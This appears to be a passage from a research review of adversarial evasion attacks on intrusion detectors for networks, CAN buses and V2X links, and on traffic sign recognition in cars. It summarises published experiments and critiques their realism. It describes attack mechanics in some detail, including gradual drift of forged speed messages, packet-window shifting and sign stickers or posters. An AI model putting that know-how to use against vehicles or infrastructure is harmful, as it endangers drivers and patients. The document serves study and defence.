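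*Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) criticises the many black-box attacks that assume unrestricted access to the target. A sender learns little from queries unless the detector blocks traffic, and even then failed attempts raise alarms. The TIKI-TAKA method that needed the fewest queries still took 357 per success, and a few hundred alarms from one source would stand out in the example above.

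Yao and colleagues built an attack meant to avoid these faults. It changes packets' timing, size and protocol fields, runs a feature extractor on the result, and uses a surrogate model to check whether the features look benign. They tested it on nine neural networks. When the attacker knew the target's features, the attack cut the detection rate by more than half for four of six kinds of malicious traffic, and by over 99% for one of those four (fuzzing, which sends a program large amounts of malformed input). When the attacker didn't know the features, it still cut the detection rate by about 30%. The objection is therefore a reason to lower the estimate of the threat, but not to dismiss the threat.

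Yao and colleagues also replayed the altered packets on a test platform built with Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. This is stronger evidence than the feature-only experiments provide, but their check that the attacks still worked was limited. For fuzzing, they report that the packet sizes were correct and that the attack took 22.56 seconds instead of 23.95, but not whether it still caused any malfunction. In another test, on ransomware traffic, one network's detection rate fell from 96% to 27%, partly because the attack switched packets between the TCP and UDP protocols. A server that expects a TCP connection would not answer a UDP packet, and Yao and colleagues warn that the changes may invalidate ransomware and backdoor attacks.

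*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) defends feature-only tests by arguing that a white-box test gives an upper bound on vulnerability, so a model that passes will also withstand weaker attackers. It adds that its small perturbations, at most 0.1 on a normalised scale, correspond to changes an attacker could plausibly make. The upper bound holds only if the test finds the best perturbation and allows every change a real attacker might make, and intruders can make large changes. Whether a change of 0.1 is plausible depends on the feature. If flow durations range from 0 to 120 seconds and the scale runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 is 12 seconds, which is 24 times the length of a flow that normally lasts half a second.

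An unrealistically strong attacker can also make a test's conclusion more reliable. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* reports that detectors withstand altered versions of known attacks better than they recognise new ones. The paper notes that its altered flows may match no real packet sequence and that its attacker sees more than a deployed detector usually reveals. But a weaker attacker would make the detectors look more robust, which would widen the gap. For an operator, the gap means that a detector can pass an adversarial test and still miss a new kind of attack.

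The best answer to the objection about queries is the attack in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026), which needs none. It exploits the fixed time windows into which many industrial detectors group packets. Suppose a detector flags any ten-second window with more than 100 packets, and an attacker's tool sends 110 in one window, the last 15 just before it closes. Delaying those 15 by a second moves them into the next window and leaves 95 in the first, without changing the contents of any packet.

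Real detectors compute many statistics for each window of traffic, and the attacker has to guess where the windows begin. On two industrial datasets, the method reduced detection of flows with enough packets to redistribute, but barely reduced detection of other flows. An attack with unlimited queries succeeded more often. Ennaji and colleagues thus provide evidence that queries make an attack stronger and that some attacks work without them.

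Nassiri (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, sensibly treats feature changes as evidence of a weakness in the model, not as proof that anyone could send traffic with those features. A bad result in feature space gives an operator good reason to run a packet-level test, but it is a poor estimate of how many intrusions would get through.

### From a missed alarm to harm

Zhang and colleagues warn that evasion could endanger healthcare, banking and industrial automation, but their experiments measure only the label the detector assigns. The consequences of evasion depend on the intruder's aim and the other defences.

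Ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment, is a typical fear in hospitals. An intruder might steal an employee's password, connect to a server, look for patient records and backups, and encrypt them days later. A network detector could catch the connection, the search or the commands sent from outside. If it misses all three, antivirus software may still stop the encryption, and a backup on a separate network may allow a quick recovery. If those fail too, staff lose access to records and test results, and the hospital may have to postpone operations or send ambulances elsewhere.

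Suppose 20 such intrusions a year reach the hospital's network, the detector normally misses 5% of them, and other defences stop 90% of those it misses (all invented numbers). The hospital then suffers a serious attack about once every ten years. If every intruder used a disguise that raised the miss rate to 60%, it would suffer 1.2 serious attacks a year. If only one intruder in 20 used the disguise, it would suffer about one every six and a half years. The share of attackers who use a disguise therefore matters as much as how well the disguise works.

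At a water or electricity utility, the worst outcome is physical damage. An intruder who reaches the control network could send commands to pumps or circuit breakers without triggering an alarm. Mechanical safety valves, protective relays and operators who can take manual control don't depend on the traffic classifier and may still prevent damage. A missed alarm is most harmful when the same network carries the readings that operators rely on, because an intruder who can falsify those readings may also delay the operators' response.

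A company may be more worried about data theft. Copying 100 gigabytes at 10 megabits a second takes about 22 hours. An intruder who slows to 1 megabit a second to look ordinary needs more than nine days. Slowing the transfer therefore gives the company more time to find the intruder by other means, but this helps only if someone is looking. Customers suffer much of the harm after the theft, since they face the same risk of identity fraud as people whose biometric and personal data is stolen.

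Some of the most striking results involved flooding attacks, which are hard to hide from the victim because the service slows down or stops. Evasion matters there if the organisation relies on the classifier to filter the flood automatically. But at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector that automatically blocks whatever it flags would cut off about 1,000 legitimate connections a day in the earlier example, even with no attacker. In a hospital, one of those connections might be a doctor's request for a scan. Kumar and colleagues point out that an attacker could cause such errors deliberately, using the detector to deny service.

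### The search for a real case

None of the papers reporting these experiments cites an incident in which an intruder used a computed adversarial example to evade a learned network detector. The closest real cases are the phishing pages discussed earlier, which evaded a web page detector with simple visual tricks.

A successful evasion raises no alarm, so investigators would probably discover it only after finding the intrusion some other way. If the organisation had kept recordings of its traffic, investigators could run the intruder's packets through the detector, remove any padding and delays that the intrusion did not need, and run them again. An alarm on the second run but not the first would show that the padding and delays had hidden the intrusion, but not that the intruder had computed them. Attackers can also slow down a scan or a password search because they expect fast traffic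 to attract attention, and the recording could look the same.

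## Testing message checks inside and between vehicles

A missed intrusion can lead to physical harm much more directly in a vehicle than on an office network. Control units brake, steer and accelerate in response to messages, so a forged message that a detector passes as normal can cause a crash.

### The CAN bus and the Jeep Cherokee

A standard CAN message carries an identifier, a length, up to eight bytes of data and error-checking bits. Every control unit on the bus receives every message. The identifier shows what the message is about, such as engine speed, but nothing in the message proves who sent it. Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* that CAN has no encryption or authentication because its designers assumed an isolated network. Anyone who controls one unit can therefore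 send messages that appear to come from another.

In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) describe how they remotely took control of the radio in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. The radio was connected to both of the car's CAN buses, but they had to replace the software on a second chip before they could send messages. They could then interfere with the engine, brakes and steering. Fortune (2015) reported that they had demonstrated the attack on a Jeep travelling on a highway. The work led Fiat Chrysler to recall 1.4 million vehicles, according to eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely* (2015).

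The attack used software flaws and control units that obeyed forged messages, not adversarial examples. It is therefore evidence of what an attacker can do from the bus, but not of whether a model can be fooled. Driver assistance had also given attackers more opportunities. Valasek and Miller note that features such as automatic parking require the steering unit to accept commands over the bus.

### Prediction and reconstruction

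The simplest detectors check timing, because most CAN messages arrive at regular intervals and an extra one stands out. In a masquerade attack, the attacker evades these detectors by silencing the real unit and sending messages in its place at the usual rate. Detecting that requires checking the data in the messages. Some detectors predict the next message from the previous ones, while others are autoencoders, which rebuild the messages they receive. Both kinds flag a message if the error exceeds a threshold.

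Suppose, with invented numbers, that a speed message arrives 50 times a second and a detector flags any reading more than 1 km/h from its prediction. If the last three readings were 60.0, 60.1 and 60.2 km/h, a sudden reading of 90 raises an alarm. An attacker who raises the reading by 0.5 km/h each time may stay within the limit, because the detector uses the forged messages it has accepted to predict the next reading. After 25 messages, or half a second, the reading is 12.5 km/h higher.

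At 100 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres in that half-second. The control units receive a forged message at the same time as the detector, so an alarm prevents a crash only if it triggers a fast automatic response. Zenden, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Resilience of Machine Learning-Based IDS for Automotive Networks*, warn that automatic responses to false alarms could needlessly put vehicles out of service. About 1% of normal training messages exceed the threshold of one detector they tested. On a bus carrying 2,000 messages a second, that rate would produce about 20 false alarms every second.

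### Six detectors and three levels of knowledge

Longari and colleagues attacked six detectors that check message data. Four are predictors and two are autoencoders. The simpler autoencoder processes one message at a time, and the other, CANdito, processes 40.

Longari and colleagues used two datasets. ReCAN contains over two hours of traffic recorded from a car in the city and on highways, and they added five kinds of artificial attack on 12 message identifiers. Car-Hacking contains attacks that researchers carried out on a real vehicle, and Longari's team used the two that forged engine speed and gear readings. The researchers kept these attacks simple for safety, and every detector caught all of them when they were unperturbed.

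Besides a white-box attacker, the tests included a grey-box attacker, who had the detector's training data but not its design and trained a surrogate on that data. The black-box attacker had neither and trained a surrogate on separate data. Each attacker started with a malicious sequence and used the gradient to change the forged messages step by step, rounding each value to one the message could carry. The attacker stopped when the anomaly score fell below the threshold or after 50 steps.

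The table shows by how many percentage points the detection rate fell. The averages are for DeepFool, the most effective of the three attack methods. It estimates an input's distance to the decision boundary and moves the input slightly past it.

| Attacker | Largest fall on ReCAN | Average fall under DeepFool, both datasets |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | 60 | 30.9 |
| Grey-box | 39 | 10.4 |
| Black-box | 43 | 10.4 |

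The black-box attacker's best result, a 43-point fall, beat the grey-box attacker's, but it came from a surrogate with the same design as its target, a pairing that the grey-box test left out. On average, having the detector's training data made almost no difference, whereas knowing the exact model tripled the damage. Both halves of each dataset came from the same recordings, which gave the black-box attacker an advantage that an outsider might lack. A surrogate trained on data from another car of the same model might do worse.

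On Car-Hacking, DeepFool cut some detection rates from 100% to about 15% at all three levels of attacker knowledge, with changes so small that their reported average rounds to zero. The other two methods had no effect on this dataset, so a tester using only those would have concluded that the detectors were immune. Longari and colleagues' full results include a grey-box attack that reduced CANdito's detection of forged gear readings to 14%, although they write that no attack evaded CANdito on this dataset. On ReCAN, CANdito was usually the hardest detector to evade.

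Some attacks on ReCAN hardly needed a perturbation to evade detection. When the attacker replaced current messages with genuine ones recorded earlier, CANdito caught only 36% and the other detectors caught fewer. The predictors also raised many false alarms on ReCAN, where only 14% to 52% of their alarms were correct, depending on the attack.

A detector may miss most forged messages and still catch an attack that uses many of them. In the most successful white-box test, a predictor's detection rate fell from 84% to 24%. If it caught each of 25 forged messages independently with probability 0.24, all 25 would pass only about 0.1% of the time (0.76²⁵). The true chance is probably much higher because consecutive messages resemble each other. Testers should therefore measure detection for complete sequences as well as for single messages.

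### Perturbations that made attacks easier to detect

Some perturbations raised the detection rate. In one ReCAN attack, forged messages gradually moved a signal to zero. Perturbations computed on CANdito increased one predictor's detection of this attack from 51% to 68%. CANdito rebuilds messages instead of predicting them, and the two models represent normal traffic differently, so a change that lowers CANdito's error can raise the predictor's. But the average perturbation was close to zero in this case, so some of the rise could come from a difference between the samples in the two tests.

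Replay attacks are a clearer example. A replayed message is a genuine one sent at the wrong moment, so a detector that looks at single messages cannot recognize it as an attack. Once the attacker alters it, the message may no longer resemble any real traffic. The one-message autoencoder caught almost none of the unaltered replays, but it caught about 7% of the altered ones in one test. An attacker who does not know the detector may therefore avoid detection more often by leaving replayed messages unaltered.

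### Whether the forged message still works

A forged message that passes the check because its value has moved back to the true speed doesn't help an attacker who wants the speed reading to drop to zero. Longari and colleagues repeatedly saw this problem when they plotted the altered signals. In some sequences, the forged values stayed near the attacker's target and escaped detection. In others, they ended up close to what the silenced unit would have sent, so the attack had almost no effect. In a third group, the method failed to disguise some or all of the messages.

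They compared examples by eye and don't report how often each outcome occurred, so we can't convert the falls in detection into a rate of successful attacks. The 60-point result needs particular caution. In that attack, which put random values in the messages, the perturbation moved the most-changed value in each message by an average of about three-quarters of its possible range. This produced a different message, although that may not matter to an attacker sending random values.

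Zenden and colleagues tried to preserve the attack by restricting what the perturbation could change. Flooding the bus, for example, requires a high sending rate and low identifiers, which have priority, so the perturbation did not change the timing and kept the identifiers low. Adversarial examples made on one neural network reduced the performance of three of the four detectors they studied.

Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, used ROAD, a dataset of over 3.5 hours of message traffic from a real vehicle running on rollers. They kept each message's identifier and length fixed and changed each data byte by at most 1 or 5 on a scale of 0 to 255. All five detectors missed more attacks, but false alarms were hard to induce. Hossain and Moriano do not claim that the altered messages kept their physical effect.

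A small change to a byte can cause a large change in the signal it encodes. Suppose a speed reading occupies two bytes and each step represents 0.01 km/h. Adding 5 to the lower byte changes the speed by 0.05 km/h, but adding 5 to the upper byte changes it by 5 × 256 steps, or 12.8 km/h. A tester should therefore set limits on the signal, in units such as km/h or degrees of steering, rather than on the bytes.

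### Preparing messages in advance

The gradient methods query a model repeatedly, which takes too long on a live bus. Longari and colleagues therefore tested whether an attacker could compute a sequence beforehand and wait for a suitable moment to send it. They took ReCAN sequences that had escaped detection completely and looked for other places in the traffic where at least ten preceding messages were identical to those before the original attack.

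This worked well for two of the 12 identifiers, whose signals changed slowly and kept returning to the same values. One sequence had nearly 1,800 possible insertion points, and about 95% of attempts succeeded when an average of 38 preceding messages matched. For the other ten identifiers, insertion points were rare, and many sequences had none. Longari and colleagues conclude that precomputation is "often possible", which somewhat overstates these results. They don't know what the two vulnerable identifiers control, so an attack could cause anything from a wrong temperature reading to a wrong braking command.

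They also had no test vehicle. The later messages in a recording stay the same whatever the attacker inserts, but in a moving car a forged speed might change how the engine or brakes behave, and the detector would also see the resulting messages.

### True signatures on false messages

With V2X, the problem extends to messages from other vehicles. Under the European standards, cars broadcast their position, speed and heading, share what their sensors detect, and warn of hazards. These messages can help a driver or an automated vehicle react to something hidden behind a truck or a building.

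Unlike CAN, V2X has standards for signing messages. A valid signature proves that the message came from someone with an authorised key and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the car was travelling at the speed it reported. Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* that an authorised sender can still report a false position or an emergency that never happened. Ashik and Hossain (2026) describe in *Analyzing the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on C-V2X–Enabled Road Safety* how an attacker can also make roads less safe without any false content, for example by reserving so many radio slots that other vehicles' messages arrive late.

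### An hour of simulated traffic

Gaber and colleagues' simulation, from November 2026, follows the effects of false messages through to collisions. It runs as a closed loop, in which a vehicle may change its speed after receiving a message, and its new movement then affects the messages it sends. The researchers wrote 76 attack profiles and sorted them into nine groups. They simulated an hour of traffic 11 times, once without attacks, once with each group, and once with all nine together.

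Each run had 1,870 vehicles, and in the attack runs, 374 of them (20%) were attackers. Only 150 of the others could change speed in response to messages. These 150 used three applications, which handled following the car ahead, emergency-braking warnings and possible collisions at intersections. The last column of the table counts collisions in which at least one vehicle was acting on a command linked to an attacked message.

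| False or altered information | Collisions | Attack-associated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 0 |
| Position, or a vehicle that stops reporting | 74 | 1 |
| Speed | 105 | 17 |
| Acceleration | 62 | 3 |
| Heading | 75 | 0 |
| Vehicle size | 66 | 0 |
| Replayed or outdated messages | 61 | 0 |
| Too many messages | 65 | 0 |
| False identities and ghost vehicles | 76 | 7 |
| Attacks on particular safety applications | 60 | 1 |
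| All groups together | 66 | 7 |

In one collision, a stationary vehicle reported a speed of 46.19 metres per second, or about 166 km/h. The car behind it used this report to choose a target speed of 18 metres per second, accelerated from almost a standstill, and hit the stationary vehicle two seconds later at about 24 km/h.

Accurate messages can spread the effect of a false one. In another sequence, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and a second vehicle began to move. The second vehicle accurately reported its own movement, which led a third to move. A check on the third vehicle's incoming messages would have found nothing false.

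Gaber and colleagues had switched off message security. For any vehicle following an application's command, they had also switched off the simulator's safe-speed check, which normally stops a vehicle from driving too fast for the gap ahead. Without that check, the car in the example had nothing to override the false report, whereas a real car might have a camera, a radar or an attentive driver. The missing signatures matter more for false identities, since an attacker would need a valid key for each, than for false speeds, which an authorised sender could have signed.

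The 66 collisions without any attack also make the totals hard to interpret. If collisions occurred independently, a count of 66 would typically vary by about eight in either direction, so the totals between 60 and 76 could all reflect chance. The increase of 39 with false speeds is probably a real effect, because it is about three times the difference that chance would typically produce between two such runs. However, the researchers ran one traffic scenario with fixed random seeds, and they caution that even the attack-associated collisions don't prove causation.

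Four attack runs had fewer collisions than the run without attacks, but this doesn't mean the attacks made the roads safer. The run that combined all the attack groups had as many collisions as the run without attacks, but the number of encounters in which two vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding rose from 794 to 859. The combined run may have been mild because its attackers were spread over all the profiles. If each attacker used one profile, only about 34 would have falsified speeds, compared with 374 in the speed run.

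### False messages and evasive messages

Gaber and colleagues did not include a detector, so the vehicles' applications simply used the values reported in these simulated messages. Such a false speed is an adversarial example only if the sender shapes it so that a model misclassifies it as genuine.

The model here would be a misbehaviour detector, which judges whether V2X messages are believable. Even a simple rule that compares speed with position might catch the stationary car if it reports 46 metres per second but the same position a second later. An evasive message has to be false enough to affect how the receiving vehicle drives, but consistent enough to pass such checks.

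Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, a paper from September 2026, tested messages altered to evade detection. They took advantage of the gaps in V2X data that arise when buildings block signals or radios lose packets. The attacker fills the gaps with values based on normal traffic. For the features that vary most, the value is

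xᵢ = μᵢ + sign(μᵢ) · k · σᵢ

where μᵢ is the feature's average in normal traffic, σᵢ is its standard deviation and k sets the size of the change. If speeds average 12 metres per second with a standard deviation of 4, and k is 0.5, the attacker fills in 14. The other gaps get the average value. The attacker needs these statistics and some knowledge of how the detector processes data, but computes no gradient and sends no queries. The perturbation is therefore designed to evade a detector without being optimised against one in the way that projected gradient descent would do it, and a stronger attack may exist.

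Sedar and Kalalas tried this on two detectors with 1% to 20% of the data missing. The attack succeeded 58% to 78% of the time against a detector trained by reinforcement learning to judge messages in sequence, and 0.3% to 35% of the time against XGBoost, a decision-tree model. The first detector's overall accuracy stayed between 88% and 93%, presumably because most of the messages were genuine, so an operator who watched only accuracy could miss the problem.

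XGBoost did worse against a second attack, which replaced some values in complete data with unusually low ones. Its F1 score fell abruptly from 0.98 to 0.83, largely because it flagged many genuine messages. The other detector's score fell gradually from 1.00 to 0.93. A manufacturer choosing between the two detectors would need to know which attack is more likely.

Both tests used simulated messages from the VeReMi dataset and only one kind of misbehaviour, random false speeds. Sedar and Kalalas altered stored data, so they did not show how an attacker would get values into the gaps over the radio. They also did not measure how vehicles would respond. As with CAN messages, moving values towards the average may remove the falsehood that made the message dangerous.

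Gaber and colleagues plan to add misbehaviour detection to their simulator, which would allow a more complete test. A tester could run the same traffic with ordinary false messages and with evasive ones, keeping the detector on and repeating each run with many random seeds. The difference in collisions would measure how much harm the evasion adds, provided that vehicles ignore the messages the detector flags.

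## Testing traffic sign recognition and the risk of crashes

Drivers can see road signs too, so an attacker has to make the software misread a sign without making people suspicious. A forged message, by contrast, can give a car false information about something its driver can't see.

Besides hiding a real sign or making a false one appear, an attacker can make the software mislabel a real sign, for example by classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Some researchers call this an altering attack.

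### Stickers on a stop sign

In the experiment that made altered road signs famous, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45". *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* describes this altering attack. The researchers had built the classifier themselves, so they knew it completely.

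To find a pattern that worked from many positions, they used a form of expectation over transformation that combined simulated views with real photographs. They first let the perturbation cover the whole sign but penalized its total size, which left changes mainly where the classifier was most sensitive. They then computed the final pattern for stickers in those places, which they designed to look like graffiti.

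The classifier gave the wrong label in all 15 laboratory images, which showed the sign from 1.5 to 12 metres away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. In four of them, its confidence in that label was below 0.5, so a system that ignores low-confidence results might have reported no sign. The team then fixed a phone to a car and drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour. The classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

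The car only carried the phone, so the experiment did not test a complete vehicle. The researchers cropped the sign out of each image by hand before giving it to the classifier. When they used partly random crops instead, the success rate fell to an average of 70%. A real system also has to find the sign in the scene, and the detector that does this may be harder to fool than a classifier.

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a reply from the same year, makes that objection in its title. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which proposes putting a sticker on the camera instead of the sign, also reports that the best detectors of the time resisted the attack. Eykholt and colleagues had limited their claims to classifiers and later extended their method to detectors.

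### Four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested that extended method and two other published hiding attacks on four recent production car models from popular US brands, which they borrowed or rented. One car recognised both stop signs and speed limit signs, one recognised only stop signs, and two recognised only speed limit signs, making five pairings of car and sign.

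The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they prepared each attack on two surrogate models. Five pairings, three attacks and two surrogates made 30 combinations, and they tested each one by driving towards the sign three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver would need it, either before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a 25 mph limit sign. The cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

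Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked. Both hid the stop sign from the same car all three times. In the table, RP2 is the method from Eykholt's team, and SIB and FTE are the other two attacks.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 |

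The published success rates were poor predictors of how the attacks performed in the tests. FTE had the highest rate, and its inventors had reported fooling an unnamed commercial car, but it failed in every test. RP2 had the lowest rate but reliably hid the stop sign from one car, so a finished product can be easier to fool than a research model.

None of the three teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks. The rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better on the models the original papers had attacked, so poor copies probably don't explain the failures. But three runs are too few to rule out occasional success, because an attack that works 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time.

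The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this estimate is too high. To keep the cars anonymous, they list five possible models, and the 33.2% includes all sales of all five brands, one of which they didn't test. Leaving out that brand lowers the figure to between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it is. They also tested only one model from each of the others, and other models may use different software.

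### Cars that remember signs

Some cars apparently store a sign's type and position until they have passed it, which may partly explain the low success rate. Wang and colleagues showed each stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved in every run as if the sign were still there.

If the car acts on a single reading, hiding a sign is harder because the car needs to read it correctly only once on the approach, but making the car detect a sign that isn't there is easier because one false reading is enough.

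Divide the approach into n moments, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let p be the probability that the attack works in any one of them. If the moments are independent, the probabilities of success are:

hiding: pⁿ

appearing: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten moments and p = 0.5, a hiding attack succeeds on about 0.1% of approaches and an appearing attack on 99.9%. Averaging over the frames would give 50% for both. To succeed on half of all approaches, a hiding attack would have to work in 93% of moments and an appearing attack in only 7%.

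The number of moments, n, depends on the car's speed. If the car can detect a sign from d metres away, travels at v metres per second and takes t seconds to memorise the sign, then n = d / (v × t). For a sign visible from 30 metres and a car that memorises it in 0.22 seconds, n is about 10 at 30 miles per hour and about 60 at 5 miles per hour.

The slow speed in the car park therefore made hiding the sign harder than it would be on a road. An attack that works in 99% of moments would hide the sign throughout 90% of approaches that last ten moments, but only 55% of those that last 60. For the cars with a memory, the measured 6.67% may understate the risk at normal speeds.

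Wang and colleagues let p vary with distance and multiply its values across the stretches of road. In their simplest example, an attack never works in one half of the approach and always works in the other. Its average success rate is 50%, but a hiding attack with this pattern would always fail and an appearing attack would always succeed.

They used this method to recalculate the success of the older attacks at 25 to 35 miles per hour. Against models that the attacker knew fully, RP2 hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames but only 6.6% of approaches, and FTE hid one in 47.5% of frames but only 5.2% of approaches. SIB did much better, at 87.1% of frames and 45.1% of approaches. The version of SIB that makes a sign appear was only about a third as successful as the hiding version by frames, but almost twice as successful by approaches, at 87.6%.

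Against models that the attacker had not seen, the three hiding attacks succeeded on average in 39.1% of frames but only 12.6% of approaches. Wang and colleagues note that the second figure is similar to the low success rate on real cars, and they take this as a sign that memory may be a major reason for the failures. But the calculation assumes normal road speeds, and it would give a much lower figure at 5 miles per hour. All six combinations tried on the one car without a memory also failed, and both successful attacks were against a car with a memory. Memory therefore can't be the only reason, and the attacks may simply transfer badly to the models in these cars.

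The formulas also ignore how similar one moment is to the next. Light, weather and print quality barely change during an approach, so an attack that works from 20 metres away will often work from 19. If each attack worked either at every moment of an approach or at none, hiding and appearing attacks with p = 0.5 would both succeed in half of all approaches.

In a less extreme case, a pattern works in 95% of moments on bright days and 5% on dull days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. The average is still 50%, but over ten moments, hiding succeeds on 30% of approaches instead of 0.1%, and appearing succeeds on 70% instead of 99.9%. Hiding is still harder, but by much less than the simple formulas suggest.

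### Posters that only software takes for signs

The strongest recent result against commercial cars is an appearing attack. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design posters that detectors mistake for signs. An attacker could put such an image on a billboard, the back of a vehicle or a T-shirt without touching a real sign.

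Their method, DiffSign, adjusts the generated image until a surrogate detector finds a sign in it, while discouraging features that would make people see one too. This exploits the different features that people and detectors rely on. When the researchers left the word "STOP" out of generated stop signs, people recognised only 19% of the images as stop signs, while a detector recognised 82%.

Outdoors, the detector the researchers had attacked reported the false sign in 83.3% of video frames overall, but in only 47.8% of frames for the stop sign at night. They also surveyed 121 people about the images. Only 21% thought they saw a real sign, and 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life, so many people would probably find the posters odd.

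Ma and colleagues then tested two commercial cars from unnamed brands. They drove each car past a 60-centimetre poster ten times per scenario while a passenger watched the displays. The poster was either ahead of the car or to the side. It imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign or, in tests of one car, a "Children Crossing" sign. After each run, the team moved the car away to clear its memory. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs.

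That is far above the 6.67% for hiding attacks, as the formulas would predict, although the cars, signs and patterns were different. Ma and colleagues don't report how the cars responded to a similar but unoptimised poster, such as a plain red ring. In a digital test, removing the part of the method that responds to the detector cut the success rate to under 1%. This suggests the optimisation matters, but the test used a research model rather than the cars' own.

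The researchers recorded only what the cars displayed. They used a driving simulator and a poster imitating a stop sign to test whether a false sign would make a vehicle stop. The simulated car stopped in all ten runs. Earlier attacks designed to make a sign appear never made it stop, mainly because the car detected their images too late to react.

### Infrared light and edge patches

Researchers developed two other recent attacks but did not try them on any commercial system. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) placed spinning blades with near-infrared lights in front of a sign. People can't see this light, but a camera without an infrared filter records a bright shape on the sign. The attacker can switch the lights on for one car and off for the next.

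The researchers filmed real stop signs and German 30 km/h signs from 5 to 20 metres away and tested 12 models on the frames. The error rate often depended on distance. With a full circle of light on the 30 km/h sign, for example, one model misread 3% of frames at 5 metres, 77% at 10 metres and 100% at 15 metres. With the lights off and the blades still turning, the models made almost no errors, so the blades did not cause the errors.

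The outcome also depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one, as Wang and colleagues point out about altering attacks in general. A car that kept its first reading would store the wrong speed limit, while one that updated it might correct the error just before passing the sign.

Kühr and colleagues also put their camera in a vehicle and drove through an indoor car park at up to 10 km/h. Seven research models misread between 23% and 98% of the frames, depending on the model and the run. The attack doesn't work in bright daylight, because the camera's exposure has to last at least one turn of the blades. An infrared filter on the camera stopped the attack completely.

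Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, confined the perturbation to a narrow ring around the edge of the sign, away from the numbers and symbols that drivers look at. They printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. The attack succeeded 78.3% of the time on the model it was made for and 43.3% to 51.7% of the time on three others.

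The success rate was already falling over the short distances in the test, and a car has to read signs from much further away. The ring's width was 4% of the image's, so on a sign that appears 40 pixels wide, the ring would be less than two pixels wide.

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes further ways to alter a sign's appearance. In one experiment, researchers used a mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier identified it as an 80 km/h sign. Other researchers used flickering lights that create stripes only in the camera's image, or patches that show up only in headlights at night. Someone inspecting these signs in normal daylight might find nothing wrong.

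### From a misread sign to a crash

The tests on commercial cars measured what appeared on a display, and several more things would have to happen before an error there led to a crash. If the car only shows signs to its driver, the driver can look at the real one. If the car changes speed by itself, the error may affect its speed before anyone notices.

A map that includes the stop sign can reveal that a detector has missed it. But Wang and colleagues found 13 major brands that offer camera-based sign recognition, and the websites and manuals for 12 of them mentioned no other source of sign data. Maps couldn't have affected the researchers' own tests, because they placed the signs only temporarily on the roof of a car park. A map is also less useful against a false speed limit, since roadworks have real temporary limits that aren't on the map.

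Radar and lidar, which measure distances with radio waves and laser light, can detect a vehicle crossing a junction. Automatic braking may then prevent a collision even if the car failed to recognize the stop sign. These sensors can't read the number on a speed limit sign, however.

The table gives invented probabilities for one car approaching a stop sign with adversarial stickers. Each applies only if all the earlier steps have happened.

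| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The camera system misses the sign | 0.3 |
| No map supplies the missing sign | 0.2 |
| The driver doesn't step in | 0.1 |
| Another vehicle is crossing | 0.05 |
| Neither vehicle brakes in time | 0.3 |

The product is 0.00009, or about one crash for every 11,000 cars. If ten cars a day rely on their software at this junction and workers clean the sign after two weeks, the chance of a crash in that time is about 1.3%. Without maps, the chance would be about 6%. An attacker who put stickers on 100 such signs could expect roughly one crash in two weeks, even if the cars had maps.

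The driver's behaviour is the least certain part of this estimate. Someone whose car has stopped correctly at hundreds of junctions may no longer be watching for signs, in which case a figure measured with alert drivers would be too optimistic.

Ma and colleagues warn of a different kind of crash, in which a false 5 km/h limit could make a car slow down suddenly and the car behind run into it. The danger depends on how hard the first car brakes. At 100 km/h, a driver who follows one second behind has a gap of about 28 metres. If the car in front makes an emergency stop, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, they would need a gap of about 42 metres to avoid a collision.

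If the car in front slows by only one metre per second each second, the gap shrinks by about a metre before the driver behind reacts. Ma and colleagues don't say whether either commercial car slowed down, so their 97% can't be converted into a crash risk.

Someone who only wants to cause a crash has easier options, such as removing a stop sign or covering it with a bag. An adversarial pattern is mainly useful to an attacker who wants to affect automated cars while human drivers see nothing unusual. Such an attack becomes more attractive as more cars respond to signs without a driver's help.

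### The evidence on real crashes

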